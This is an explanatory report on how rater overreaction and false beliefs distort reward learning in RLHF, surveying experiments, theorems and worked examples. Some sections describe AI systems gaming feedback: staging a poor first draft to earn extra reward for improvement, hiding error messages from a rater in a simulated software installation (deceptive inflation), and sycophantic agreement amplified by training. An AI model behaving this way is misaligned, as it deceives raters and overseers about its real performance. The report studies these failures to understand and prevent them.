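The researchers kept the goal the same for everyone and changed only what participants believed about the ground. They randomly assigned each participant to maps that showed either grass or ice. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely Elfie was to slip on a route along the edge, and drew some routes of their own. The researchers then showed each participant one of two messages at random. The safe message described stable tiles on which Elfie would not slip by accident, while the danger message described extremely slippery tiles that sloped towards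 the cliffs. Neither message told participants which route to choose.

After rating the risk again, participants gave three kinds of feedback in random order:

- In the comparison game, they picked the better of two routes.
- In the correction game, they dragged points on a planned route to change it.
- In the off-switch game, they placed up to five obstacles, each of which stopped Elfie and forced a new plan from that point.

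Each game had five scored rounds. Elfie never set off, so participants could not learn about the ground by watching. The researchers measured how close the feedback came to the best routes for slippery ground rather than firm ground. The table gives their results in standard deviations, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Effect | Grass | Ice |
|---|---|---|
| Safe message (compared with danger) on perceived risk | −1.326 | −0.918 |
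| One extra unit of perceived risk on caution in the feedback | 0.448 | 0.356 |
| Safe message on caution, through perceived risk | −0.593 (−0.920 to −0.292) | −0.327 (−0.547 to −0.149) |
| Safe message on caution, by other routes | −0.475 | −0.662 |

The third row is the product of the first two and gives the indirect effect, the part of the message's influence that passed through the change in perceived risk. It made up just over half of the total effect with grass and about a third with ice. The difference between the two indirect effects was not statistically significant.

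The remaining effect is harder to interpret because the five-point scale may have missed some of what participants believed about the ground. Some participants may also have picked the route they thought the researchers wanted, although Shaheen and colleagues tried to prevent this by describing the ground instead of giving orders.

The researchers assigned the messages at random, so the evidence that the messages changed the feedback is strong. The evidence for the indirect effect is somewhat weaker because the researchers did not randomize perceived risk. Cautious people may both see more danger and prefer longer routes. The researchers reduced this problem by adjusting for each participant's earlier risk ratings and routes, but they could not rule it out.

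The effects did not differ significantly between the three kinds of feedback, so a developer shouldn't expect to avoid the problem of raters' false beliefs by asking for corrections instead of comparisons. However, the trial could have been too small to detect a modest difference.

Professional raters may behave differently from these participants, who were 20 years old on average and nearly all affiliated with Arizona State University. The two messages also contradicted each other completely, whereas a rater's mistaken belief is usually more subtle. Participants never saw outcomes either, and in practice seeing them might correct a false belief. Shaheen and colleagues doubt that this would always happen, since someone who keeps Elfie away from the edge never finds out that the edge is safe.

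### Beliefs about the system's ability

A rater also has to guess what the AI system will do next. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a car that can reach its destination by a short road along a cliff or a long road away from the cliff. The short road is better for a perfect driver, but a poor driver may go over the edge. A rater who overestimates how well the car drives will prefer the clip of the cliff road, and training on that preference could lead to a crash.

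In their model, raters score each action by how well it would turn out if the system then behaved as they expect it to.

The researchers tested whether such beliefs matter by showing people videos from a driving simulator. One group watched a car obey the traffic laws and successfully overtake a slower car. A second group watched the car drift across lanes and crash into obstacles, and a control group saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. All the clips showed legal driving, but the car drove faster in one clip of each pair and more cautiously in the other. In one pair, for example, the car overtook a slow vehicle in one clip and stayed behind it in the other.

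People who had seen the crash gave more cautious answers than people who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. If we pick one person at random from each group, the probability that the person who saw the crash is the more cautious is 31 percentage points higher than the probability that the other person is. The control group did not differ significantly from either of the other groups.

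This evidence is weaker than that from the elf experiment. Dandekar and colleagues recruited 259 people but analysed only 138 (46 in each group). They excluded most of the others for failing quality checks, and removed eight at random to make the groups equal. They also counted only answers for which people reported extremely high confidence. If the videos affected people's confidence, this could have created or exaggerated a difference between the groups.

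The researchers tested how such beliefs affect training by using simulated raters and an agent on a small grid with a goal and two cliffs. The agent made a fixed share of its moves at random, and the raters assumed either the right share or a wrong one. Raters with accurate beliefs usually produced a better agent, but not always. When half of the moves were random, the agent's average score was −7.36 if the raters knew this and −8.45 if they expected no random moves. When only a tenth of the moves were random, the average score was 1.47 if the raters knew this and 3.11 if they expected none.

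Dandekar and colleagues also prove a limit on the damage in a simple case. If the rater misjudges the value of one action in one situation by delta, the trained system's expected total reward falls by at most:

delta / (1 − gamma)

Gamma is the discount factor, which sets how much future rewards count. If gamma is 0.9, an error of 1 can lead to a total loss of up to 10, because the system may return to the same situation many times. The proof assumes that raters compare single moves without noise and that the system follows all their preferences.

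### Testing forecasts and ratings together

Neither experiment measured overreaction. Participants who believed the danger message were right to become more cautious, because it stated that the ground was extremely slippery. Those who saw the car crash had some reason to trust the car less, but nobody calculated how much one crash should have lowered their trust. Both studies support the claim that beliefs affect feedback, but neither trained a reward on the feedback it collected from people, so the effect on a learned reward remains an inference.

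A developer could answer both questions at once with an artificial series whose rho is 0. For example, the developer could show raters a coding assistant's weekly test scores and tell them the long-run average and that each week's result is independent of the last. The developer would randomly make the final score high or low, then ask raters to forecast next week's score and rate the assistant's likely future work. Some raters should give only the rating, in case stating a forecast changes it.

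The final score contains no information about the following week, so it should change neither the forecasts nor the ratings. If a high score raises both, the raters overreact, and the error probably affects their feedback. If it raises only the forecasts, the error does not affect the ratings, at least in this task. If it raises only the ratings, raters may be rewarding good past work, and the developer would have to determine whether the ratings reflect a false belief or a real preference before correcting anything.

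## How overreaction distorts the learned reward

If raters overreact and their forecasts affect their ratings, the damage to the learned reward depends on which options they compare. Sometimes overreaction only makes them more certain of a correct ranking, but sometimes it reverses the ranking.

### Two coding assistants

A developer wants to know which of two coding assistants, A and B, will do better next week. The rater sees each assistant's last two weekly test scores, given in points above or below their shared long-run average. The scores have a persistence (rho) of 0.5, and the rater has a theta of 1, so they react to news twice as strongly as the evidence warrants.

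| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Last week's score | 0 | 6 |
| This week's score | 4 | 5 |
| Correct expectation for this week | 0 | 3 |
| Surprise | 4 | 2 |
| Correct forecast for next week, made last week | 0 | 1.5 |
| Correct forecast for next week, made now | 2 | 2.5 |
| Rater's forecast for next week | 4 | 3.5 |

B is the better choice because its current score is higher, and in this kind of series older scores don't improve the prediction. But A has beaten expectations by more. A correct forecast would rise by 2 for A and by 1 for B, but the rater raises them by 4 and 2, which puts A ahead. With beta at 1, raters with correct forecasts would choose A 38% of the time, while these raters choose it 62% of the time. An engineer who assumes the raters' forecasts are correct will conclude that A is worth 0.5 more than B, when it is worth 0.5 less.

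A formula from Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer's *Diagnostic Expectations and Credit Cycles* (2017) shows where the error comes from. When the average is 0, it amounts to:

rater's forecast = rho × latest score + rho × theta × surprise

Here both weights are 0.5. The weight on the latest score is correct, but the weight on the surprise should be 0. A reward model that has both numbers as inputs and enough ratings will learn both weights, so it will give every new assistant an extra half point for each point by which the assistant beat expectations.

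A reward model whose only input was the latest score could not learn the second weight, and in this example it would rank the assistants correctly. But reward models for language models usually process the same text as the rater, so they can detect any improvement the text describes.

### Why the cause of overreaction matters

A theta of 1 is slightly above the range researchers have measured, and another explanation fits the experiments with random numbers better than diagnostic expectations do. The table shows how raters would judge A and B with other values of theta and under the rival explanations.

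| Type of rater | Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Share choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2 | 2.5 | 38% |
| Diagnostic, theta = 0.34 (as with random numbers) | 2.7 | 2.8 | 46% |
| Diagnostic, theta = 0.5 (as with economic forecasters) | 3 | 3 | 50% |
| Diagnostic, theta = 0.9 (as with stock analysts) | 3.8 | 3.4 | 60% |
| Extrapolates half of the latest change | 6 | 4.5 | 82% |
| Overestimates rho (0.8 instead of 0.5) | 3.2 | 4 | 31% |
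| Uses the latest value as a guide to the average (weight of one half) | 3 | 3.8 | 32% |

Diagnostic raters rank A first only if theta is above 0.5. With a lower theta they still favour B, but by too little.

Raters of the last two types also overreact, but they rank A and B correctly because they ignore last week's scores. They make ranking errors when the options differ in persistence. Suppose one assistant scored 10 this week by luck (a rho of 0), and another scored 4 because it permanently improved (a rho of 1). The correct forecasts are 0 and 4. In the experiments by Afrouzi and colleagues, participants forecast as if rho were 0.45 in the first case and 0.99 in the second. Raters like them would forecast 4.5 for the lucky assistant and 4.0 for the improved one, and only 37% would choose the improved one, instead of 98%.

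A developer who knows only that raters overreact can't tell which comparisons they will get wrong, because that depends on why they overreact. The learned reward will favour recent improvement if raters have diagnostic expectations, and lucky results if they overestimate persistence.

### When the error is harmless

If A and B had both scored 0 last week, this week's scores of 4 and 5 would have been complete surprises. A diagnostic rater with a theta of 1 would then forecast 4 and 5 instead of 2 and 2.5. Because every forecast doubles, B still has the higher forecast, and the share of raters choosing it rises from 62% to 73%. As in the boiler example, changing beta, here from 1 to 2, can compensate for the error. More general theorems describe which other mistakes about raters are harmless in this way.

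The earlier scores don't have to be 0, as long as they are equal. If both assistants had scored 6 last week, the rater would forecast 2.5 for A and 3.5 for B. The gap would again be 1 instead of 0.5, and the order would be correct.

Raters of language models usually compare two answers to the same prompt. Overreacting to news in that prompt can still bias the comparison, because the news may matter more for one answer than for the other. Suppose a shopkeeper asks whether to close and sell the lease after one bad month. The value of staying open depends on future sales, while the value of selling the lease today does not. A rater who overreacts to the bad month will underestimate future sales and be too favourable to the answer that recommends closing.

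The same problem arises after good news, even if raters double every forecast. Suppose one piece of advice gains the shopkeeper 3 (in thousands of dollars) today, and another gains nothing today but can be expected to bring in 2 next month. Raters forecast 4 instead of 2. With beta at 1, 73% of them choose the advice that pays later, whereas only 27% would if their forecasts were accurate. A different beta cannot correct this, because beta multiplies present and future gains alike. A system trained on such ratings would learn to prefer advice with attractive prospects over advice that gains more today.

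Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* that people judge unfinished work partly by how they expect it to continue, as Knox and colleagues also argue. They cite older psychology research but did not test the claim on raters. If they are right, many ratings of unfinished work are the sum of a present result and a forecast, and overreaction changes only the forecast.

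*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) warns that some raters may neglect longer-term consequences, which is the opposite mistake. A rater who doubles the forecast of 2 but then gives the future half its proper weight gets back to 2 and chooses correctly by accident. A developer who corrected only one of these errors would make that rater's judgments worse.

### Why overreaction can cost more than underreaction

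Some economic theory suggests that overreacting is more dangerous than underreacting. Whitmeyer (2023), in *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules*, gives the example of a gamble that pays 20 if a claim is true and loses 30 if it is false. The gamble is worth taking only if the claim is more than 60% likely to be true. The chance starts at 50%, and then news arrives that should raise it to about 56%. Someone who reacts correctly declines the gamble both before and after the news, and loses nothing. Someone who overreacts and raises the chance to 62.5% accepts a gamble that loses about 1.9 on average, and would have been better off without the news. If both payoffs were a thousand times larger, this person would still accept and would lose a thousand times as much.

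People who underreact can miss a good gamble, but on average they do at least as well with news as without it. Their new opinion lies between the old one and the correct one, so if they wrongly accept a gamble after bad news, they must have found it attractive before the news. Their opinion was correct then, so the gamble has a positive average payoff across all the news that might have arrived.

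*The Perils of Overreaction* (von Beringe and Whitmeyer, 2024) proves that an adversary can cause an arbitrarily large expected loss to someone who overreacts to news, but cannot cause any expected loss to someone who underreacts. The adversary designs the person's options knowing how the person reacts to news, but without seeing the news.

The coding assistants show the same asymmetry. Without this week's scores, a rater would forecast 0 for A and 1.5 for B, and would correctly choose B. The overreacting rater chooses A after seeing the scores, so seeing them made the choice worse. Suppose a third assistant, C, fell from 6 to 3, exactly as expected. The correct forecasts are 2 for A and 1.5 for C. A rater who revises forecasts by only half as much as warranted predicts 1 for A and 1.5 for C, and wrongly chooses C. But this rater would also have chosen C without the scores, so seeing them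 did no harm.

For the learned reward, however, the two mistakes are equally bad. Each reverses the order of two assistants and makes the learned gap between them wrong by 1. The theorem gives a developer little reason to prefer raters who underreact, because it compares people before and after they see the news, while the developer wants to know how far the reward is from the truth.

The theorem's unlimited losses also require unlimited stakes and someone who designs the choices to do harm. Raters rarely face either, and Dandekar and colleagues' bound shows that, at least in a simple case, a limited misjudgment causes a limited loss. But training resembles such a person in one respect, because it favours the behaviour with the highest learned reward, including behaviour that raters overestimate.

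*The social value of overreaction to information* (2024) describes a market in which a little overreaction can make people better off as a group, because they act more on their private information and others can learn from what they do. Raters who all read the same answer have little private information to reveal, so this benefit probably doesn't extend to them.

### What training adds

So far the assistants' scores have been fixed. During training, a system's behaviour changes in whatever direction raises its reward. For a rater with diagnostic expectations, a theta of 1 and a rho of 0.5, the forecast simplifies to:

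rater's forecast = latest score − 0.25 × earlier score

Lowering A's earlier score by 1 therefore raises its reward by 0.25. Suppose an assistant can score 4 in both weeks. The rater forecasts 3 if it does, but 4 if it scores 0 in the first week and 4 in the second. The correct forecast is 2 in both cases. Training could therefore teach the system to stage an improvement, for example by writing a poor first draft and then a good revision. This could happen without any intention to mislead, because training makes highly rewarded behaviour more common whatever its cause.

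Staging an improvement helps only if the poor start loses little reward. If the rating also counted the first week's work in full, each point held back would lose 1 and gain 0.25. The gain per point is theta × rho², so it is larger for more persistent series and reaches 0.73 when theta and rho are both 0.9. Raters who merely overestimate rho ignore the earlier score, so they provide no incentive to stage an improvement.

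A developer could easily miss this problem before training. Bordalo and colleagues point out that diagnostic forecasts are correct on average, because good and bad surprises cancel out. Forecasts of an untrained system's performance might therefore show no overall bias. The bias would appear once training made good surprises more common than bad ones.

Training can also turn a modest majority among raters into nearly uniform behaviour. Under ideal training with the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, the odds of one behaviour over another change by this factor:

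exp(reward gap / penalty strength)

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, use this formula to calculate how a shared shift in ratings changes a model's behaviour. They consider raters whose preferences change under stressful working conditions, and they present this as a hypothetical effect whose size nobody has measured in real systems. But the arithmetic is the same for any shift that raters share. The table applies the formula to A and B, treated as two kinds of behaviour that the starting model produces equally often.

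| Penalty strength | Share of A after training on correct ratings | Share of A after training on overreacting ratings (theta = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 62% |
| 0.5 | 27% | 73% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 99.3% |

With a weak penalty, the system almost always produces the behaviour that 62% of raters preferred. If only one rater in five overreacts, 43% of all ratings favour A, and B keeps the higher reward. At a penalty strength of 0.1, the system then produces A about 5% of the time, seven times as often as it should. Real training only approximates this formula, so these numbers are a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

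### Raters who cannot see everything

A forecast is a belief about something the rater cannot see yet. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies a related problem, in which raters see only part of what an AI system has already done. In its model, a rater forms a belief about the unseen part and follows the Boltzmann rule using the value they expect under that belief. The learner wrongly assumes that the rater saw everything. If the same events always look the same to the rater, and the learner has unlimited comparisons, the learned reward measures how good the behaviour looks to the rater. Training then favours the behaviour that looks best on average.

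Lang and colleagues define two ways in which such a system can be worse than the truly best one:

- In deceptive inflation, the rater overestimates the system by more, and the system looks better as a result.
- In overjustification, the rater underestimates the system by less, but the system performs worse, because it gives up real value to make a good impression.

They give the example of a doctoral student who meets with an advisor for an hour a week. The student could explain the past week's work in 15 minutes and use the rest to discuss next steps. Spending the whole hour on the past week would leave the advisor better informed, but would waste time they both needed.

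Lang and colleagues also simulated a system that installs software while the rater reads a log of its work. In one task the system could hide error messages. When the simulated rater thought there was a 50% chance that a silent log concealed a failure, the trained system hid its errors. In another task a successful installation left no message, but the system could choose to print a long log that the rater would rather not read. When the rater thought there was a 10% chance that silence meant success, the trained system printed the long log. When the rater put that chance at 90%, the system skipped the installation.

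The paper's main theorem is that at least one of the two failures must occur if the same events always look the same to the rater, the system that looks best is not among the truly best, and the truly best system it is compared with is not among those that look best.

The proof starts from the difference between how good a system looks and how good it is. On average, this difference equals the rater's overestimates minus their underestimates. It is larger for the system that looks best than for the truly best system, because the first system looks better and performs worse. The rater must therefore overestimate the first system more, or underestimate it less.

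The gap between appearance and truth disappears if the rater knows exactly how the system behaves and reasons perfectly about what they see. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic. Raters who overreact would not reason perfectly even if they knew exactly how the system behaves.

One of the paper's mathematical examples resembles staged improvement. The system starts at random in a good or bad position, and the rater cannot always tell which. Training can teach the system to give up some reward to hide a bad start or reveal a good one. With an overreacting rater, the system may also give something up to change what the rater believes about its start, but it benefits from revealing a bad start, because the contrast with what follows raises the rater's forecast.

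The theorem holds however unreasonable the rater's beliefs are, so it might extend to forecasts if we treat the future as the part of events that the rater cannot see. Staging an improvement would then be a case of deceptive inflation. The rater overestimates the steady assistant by 1 and the staged one by 2, and prefers the staged one. Lang and colleagues do not discuss overreaction, so this extension is an inference.

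### Evidence from sycophancy

The best evidence that training amplifies a bias concerns sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to agree with users who are wrong. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove that light training makes agreement more common if, among the starting model's answers, those that agree with the user's mistake have a higher average reward than those that correct it. With heavier training, a few agreeing answers with extremely high rewards can matter more than the average. The effect is small if the starting model almost always agrees or almost always corrects, because its answers then vary little in whether they agree.

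If the standard choice rule describes the raters' choices, the average reward is higher for agreement exactly when the average log-odds of choosing an agreeing answer over a correcting one are positive. Raters can choose agreement in most comparisons without meeting this condition. Suppose they choose an agreeing answer 60% of the time against each of nine corrections, but only 1% of the time against a tenth, especially clear one. They choose agreement in 54% of all comparisons, yet the average log-odds are slightly negative, so light training would make agreement less common.

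Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreeing with a user's mistaken belief. They added such a belief to each factual question, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers per prompt, and scored the answers with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward for roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts.

The researchers next had a language model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made agreement more common on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and less common on the others. They had measured the rewards on a different model's answers, so this tested whether the prediction held for new answers.

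The proofs assume unlimited comparisons and perfect training. The experiments used existing reward models, so they support the link from reward to behaviour but not the one from raters to reward. Length is a second example of amplification. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that raters tend to choose the longer of two answers, and that RLHF greatly amplifies a slight preference for length in the data.

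These results concern agreement and length, which are not forecasts, so applying them to overreaction is another inference. The mathematics still applies, because the first result of Shapira and colleagues holds for any behaviour, including staged improvement. If the starting model sometimes improves after a poor start, and the reward for this is too high, training should make it more common. But nobody appears to have measured whether reward models assign extra reward for surprise.

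To tell whether overreaction has distorted the learned reward, a developer would have to compare behaviours that reach the same result from different starting points, and check whether the reward is higher for those that started badly. An increase in good surprises during training would not be enough evidence, because better performance is surprising at first and would make good surprises more common even if raters' forecasts were perfect.

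## Keeping the standard model of the rater

The easiest response to overreacting raters is to keep the standard model, which treats their errors as purely random, and accept a somewhat less accurate learned reward. A variant that takes slightly more work keeps the formula but adjusts beta.

### The case for changing nothing

*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) notes that the Boltzmann-rational model is the most common model of human feedback and that, though incomplete, it captures the fact that people make more mistakes when two options are close in value. The model needs no data beyond the ratings. A replacement would need the missing estimate of raters' theta and would still be wrong to some degree. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that researchers can't realistically remove every such error, except perhaps in very narrow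 domains.

Overreaction may also do less harm than the example of the two coding assistants suggests. In that example, A had the larger surprise and B had the better prospects, so overreaction could easily reverse their ranking. Suppose the developer instead picks assistants at random, with scores that follow the same rule (a persistence of 0.5 and bell-shaped shocks). A rater with a theta of 1 then has a higher forecast for the wrong assistant in about 8% of pairs, and a rater with a theta of 0.5 does in about 5%. In most of these pairs, the two assistants are close, so choosing the wrong one does little harm.

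Training weakens this argument, because it can amplify reversals that are rare in the original comparisons.

### What survives a wrong model

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors in the model of a person leave the learned reward usable. In their setting, an engineer infers what someone wants from unlimited data on how that person acts. Their most encouraging result is a proof that the engineer can use the Boltzmann model and still learn a reward with the right optimal behaviour, as long as, in every situation, the person takes the truly best action more often than any other. The rest of the person's choices can follow almost any pattern.

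Suppose another assistant, D, scored 8 in both weeks. The correct forecast for next week is 4 for D, 2 for A and 2.5 for B. Raters with a theta of 1 forecast 6, 4 and 3.5. If they choose one of the three with beta at 1, 82% choose D, 11% choose A and 7% choose B. The engineer correctly concludes that D is best, but wrongly ranks A above B.

That is good enough if the best option is always available and training always finds it. In practice, a trained system still produces some second-best and third-best behaviour because training penalises it for drifting from the starting model. It may also meet situations where nothing like D is available.

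The full ranking is much more fragile. Skalse and Abate prove that it stays correct only if the engineer's sole mistake is a wrong beta and the person's true beta is the same in every situation. This fits the earlier examples, in which doubling every forecast did no harm until raters had to weigh a forecast against money today.

Even so, the Boltzmann model tolerates more error than the older assumption that people always act optimally, which Skalse and Abate show tolerates none. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) finds a similar limit for people who are still learning a task. If the engineer knows only that such a person's average loss from mistakes shrinks towards zero, the engineer can recover only the person's preferred action in each situation.

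Even the weaker guarantee fails when a person has false beliefs about what leads to what. Skalse and Abate show that if a person's beliefs about transitions differ from those the engineer assumes, the engineer will learn the wrong optimal behaviour for some rewards. Assuming the wrong discount factor has the same effect in nearly every environment.

Raters who overestimate persistence have this kind of false belief. Diagnostic raters arguably do too, if we count last week's score as part of the current situation, although Skalse and Abate don't discuss overreaction. Such raters may still pick the best option most often for their actual reward, as they did with D, but the engineer can't rely on this without knowing the reward.

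This negative result is based on exact agreement, so it does not distinguish small mistakes from large ones. In 2023 Skalse and Abate expected that nearly correct beliefs would lead to nearly correct behaviour, but left the question for later work.

### Why a small false belief can matter

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measured the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. Rewards that rank all policies in the same order are at distance 0, rewards that rank them in opposite orders are at distance 1, and unrelated rewards are at about 0.5. They proved that if the engineer is even slightly wrong about a person's beliefs, nobody can guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the learned reward and the true one, so in the worst case the learned reward is no closer to the true one than an unrelated reward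 is.

Suppose a plan has a 51% chance of gaining 50 and a 49% chance of losing 50, so it is worth 1 on average. A rater who puts the chance of success at 49% thinks the plan is worth −1 and usually rejects it. An error of two percentage points changes the sign of the rater's estimate because the possible gain and loss are large and almost cancel. An engineer who assumes that the rater knows the true chance will conclude that the rater cares less about the gain than about the loss.

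Skalse and Abate give a stranger example on a grid. A step to the right goes right on firm ground, but on slippery ground it goes right, up and right, or down and right with equal probability. Suppose someone dislikes moving straight to the right (−1), enjoys skidding diagonally to the right (2), and feels the opposite about moving left. If they believe the ground is slippery, they expect a step to the right to be worth 1 on average, so they keep stepping right. An engineer who assumes this person knows the ground is firm will conclude that they like going straight to the right.

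Few people have such tastes, but the theorem covers every possible reward, however odd. An engineer who can rule out the odd ones in advance may get a useful guarantee back. However, the true reward must be among those that remain, and Skalse and Abate warn that this isn't easy to ensure.

### When a better model gives a better reward

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reaches a more optimistic conclusion, but first proves a negative result. When actions can vary continuously, a person can behave almost exactly as the engineer's model predicts, and the engineer can still infer a badly wrong reward. Suppose an action is a number between 0 and 1, and someone prefers low numbers but greatly overvalues actions in a range next to 1 that is so narrow it barely affects their overall behaviour. If the only action in the data falls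 in that range, the engineer infers a preference for high numbers.

Hong and colleagues consider this too contrived to worry about in practice. Under a condition called strong log-concavity, they prove that the error has a limit:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × divergence

The divergence measures how far the person's real choice probabilities are from those the engineer's model predicts, and is 0 if they match. The number c is larger when choices respond more sharply to the reward. The condition roughly means that if a rising reward has made some action less likely, a further rise never makes it more likely again. Hong and colleagues found that this natural-sounding condition fails in a simple three-by-three grid, because going up is best there when the reward is low or high but not in between.

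In the example of the two coding assistants, the limit is too loose to rule out learning the opposite of the truth. Suppose each point of next week's score is worth 1 to raters, and the engineer knows the correct forecasts but not this value. When 62% choose A, the best-fitting value is −1, as if the raters wanted low scores, so the squared error is 4. The divergence is only 0.12, but c is only about 0.06, because the forecasts for A and B are so close that choices between them provide little information about the reward. The formula therefore gives a limit of about 4.2, so the theorem holds despite the reversed sign.

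For false beliefs about transitions, Hong and colleagues add a limit on the divergence:

divergence ≤ 2 × number of actions × largest reward × belief error / (1 − gamma)²

The belief error is the largest total difference between the believed and true probabilities of an action's outcomes, and gamma is the discount factor. Halving the belief error halves the limit, and in this sense better models of people lead to better rewards. Looking further ahead (a higher gamma) makes the limit much weaker. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) also finds that the error depends on the sum of belief mistakes over the whole course of events, but there the mistaken beliefs are the learner's.

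The limit is too loose to predict the damage. Hong and colleagues tested it on small grids with five actions, a gamma of 0.98 and rewards of up to 4. With these settings, the formula multiplies the belief error by 100,000, so their experiments are more informative than the formula.

In the grids, a simulated person could head for a distant goal worth 3 or stop at a nearer place worth 1, and had to avoid lava. Each move had a 30% chance of going astray, but the person underestimated this chance and so was too willing to head for the goal. The engineer had to infer what the goal was worth. In all three grids, small differences in behaviour led to small errors in the inferred reward. The same was true in Lunar Lander, a game of landing a spacecraft, where the engineer had to infer the position of the landing pad from the behaviour of simulated pilots who misjudged how strongly the engines pushed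 the craft sideways.

Hong and colleagues also collected flights from ten real people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate these people and mixed it with a near-perfect pilot in the engineer's model. The estimated position of the pad became more accurate as the imitation's share of the mix grew.

This is encouraging, but the experiment moved the model straight towards the truth. Real improvements may not, for example if a developer corrects for raters' overreaction but not for their neglect of the future. The engineer in these tests also had only one number to infer.

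### Worse than learning nothing

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found much greater harm. They simulated people with several biases, including short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control over chance, in small random environments with 64 possible rewards. A learner used each person's actions to calculate how likely each reward was. When it wrongly assumed Boltzmann noise, the results could be worse than if it had ignored the behaviour altogether.

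The researchers scored the learner by its log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward. Log loss penalizes confident mistakes severely. Suppose an engineer thinks raters are equally likely to value each point of next week's score at 1 or at −1, and then sees 62 raters out of 100 choose A over B. The true value is 1, but the engineer doesn't know that the raters have a theta of 1.

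| Beta the engineer assumes | Probability given to the truth | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0006% | 12.0 |
| 0.1 | 23% | 1.5 |
| 0 (ratings ignored) | 50% | 0.7 |

With beta at 1, the engineer would have done far better to ignore the ratings, and more ratings would only make the engineer more confident in the wrong answer.

Chan and colleagues also found that a biased person can reveal more than a rational one if the learner knows the bias. In a driving simulation, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way however much they valued speed. One who planned only three steps ahead merged if speed mattered little, but left the road to overtake if it mattered a lot. When the learner had the correct model of each driver, its log loss was 0.69 for the short-sighted driver and 1.38 for the far-sighted one, barely better than the 1.39 from ignoring the behaviour.

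In many cases, a learner that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann noise. If this carries over to overreaction, even a rough estimate of theta could help a developer. However, neither Chan and colleagues nor Hong and colleagues simulated overreaction to news.

The two papers mostly answer different questions, though they seem to disagree about how much a wrong model matters. Hong and colleagues start from a correct model and ask how fast the error grows as the bias grows. Chan and colleagues ask what happens when the bias is already there and the learner assumes the wrong kind. They also measure error differently. When the engineer mistakes a value of 1 for −1, the squared error is 4 however many people have rated, while the log loss keeps growing as ratings accumulate.

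Squared error can also make a serious mistake look small, which is one reason Skalse and Abate give for rejecting it. Values of 0.01 and −0.01 are almost equal by this measure, but an AI system trained on one would do the opposite of a system trained on the other.

For a developer, the choice between the two pictures depends on the size of the overreaction. If the raters' theta were 0.1, the engineer comparing A and B would estimate the value of a point at 0.8 instead of 1, which is nearly harmless. At 0.5 the engineer would learn nothing from this pair, and above 0.5 the estimate would have the wrong sign.

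### Fitting beta to the raters

A developer can keep the standard model but estimate beta instead of guessing it. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) proposes a calibration step in which researchers tell people which reward to pursue, collect their feedback, and choose the beta that best explains it. The researchers then use this beta to infer rewards they don't know. Many earlier studies had set beta to 1.

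When simulated people made purely random errors, the fitted beta worked about as well as the true one. Guessing too low was much safer than guessing too high. Someone who never makes mistakes is consistent with any beta, so a low guess does little harm. But each time a person chooses a worse option, that choice becomes exponentially less likely under the true reward as the assumed beta rises. The table above shows the same effect.

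Suppose a developer calibrates beta by asking raters which of two assistants, A and B, will score higher next week. The true reward is now fixed, and 62% of raters choose the worse assistant. No positive beta can explain this, because the formula always gives the better option at least half of the choices. The best available beta is 0, which means ignoring such ratings instead of learning the wrong ranking from them.

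Other pairs need a different beta. If both assistants had scored 0 last week, the best beta would be 2. If half the pairs were like that and half were like A and B, the best single beta would be about 0.44. That is too low for the pairs that raters judge well and much too high for A and B. After 100 ratings of A and B, the engineer in the table would still be more than 99% sure of the wrong answer.

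A low beta also protects the engineer only if something else limits the reward, such as a short list of possible rewards or a strong starting assumption. Ghosal and colleagues used a list of 1,000 possible rewards. An ordinary reward model has no such list, so halving beta would only double its fitted rewards and leave A ahead of B.

Ghosal and colleagues also tested fitted betas on simulated people with systematic biases. Fitting beta helped when people were short-sighted or cared mainly about the most intense moment of an experience, but it made no difference when they were too optimistic or pessimistic about what would happen next. Even where fitting beta helped, knowing the actual bias often helped far more.

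Optimism resembles overreaction more than the other biases do, since both involve false beliefs about what will happen. A rater who overreacts looks like an optimist after good news and a pessimist after bad news. This suggests that fitting beta would do little to correct for overreaction, though nobody appears to have tried it.

The evidence from real people is limited. Seven volunteers guided a robot around a grid with deliberately slippery controls and also compared pairs of routes. Fitting beta improved the rewards learned from their demonstrations, which were hard to give, but made little difference for the comparisons, which they answered almost perfectly. The benefit was especially large when the system could choose which kind of feedback to request, because it could use the fitted beta to judge which kind was more reliable.

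### A separate beta for each comparison

If one beta can't suit every comparison, the developer can lower it only where a bias is likely. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* describes a way to do this with a language model as a judge. The judge reads the prompt, the two answers and the rater's choice, and estimates the chance that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. The comparison then gets its own beta:

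beta = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (cut-off − chance of bias)))

In the main experiment, k was 30 and the cut-off was 0.4. A comparison with a 30% chance of bias therefore gets a beta of 0.95, and one with a 50% chance gets a beta of 0.05.

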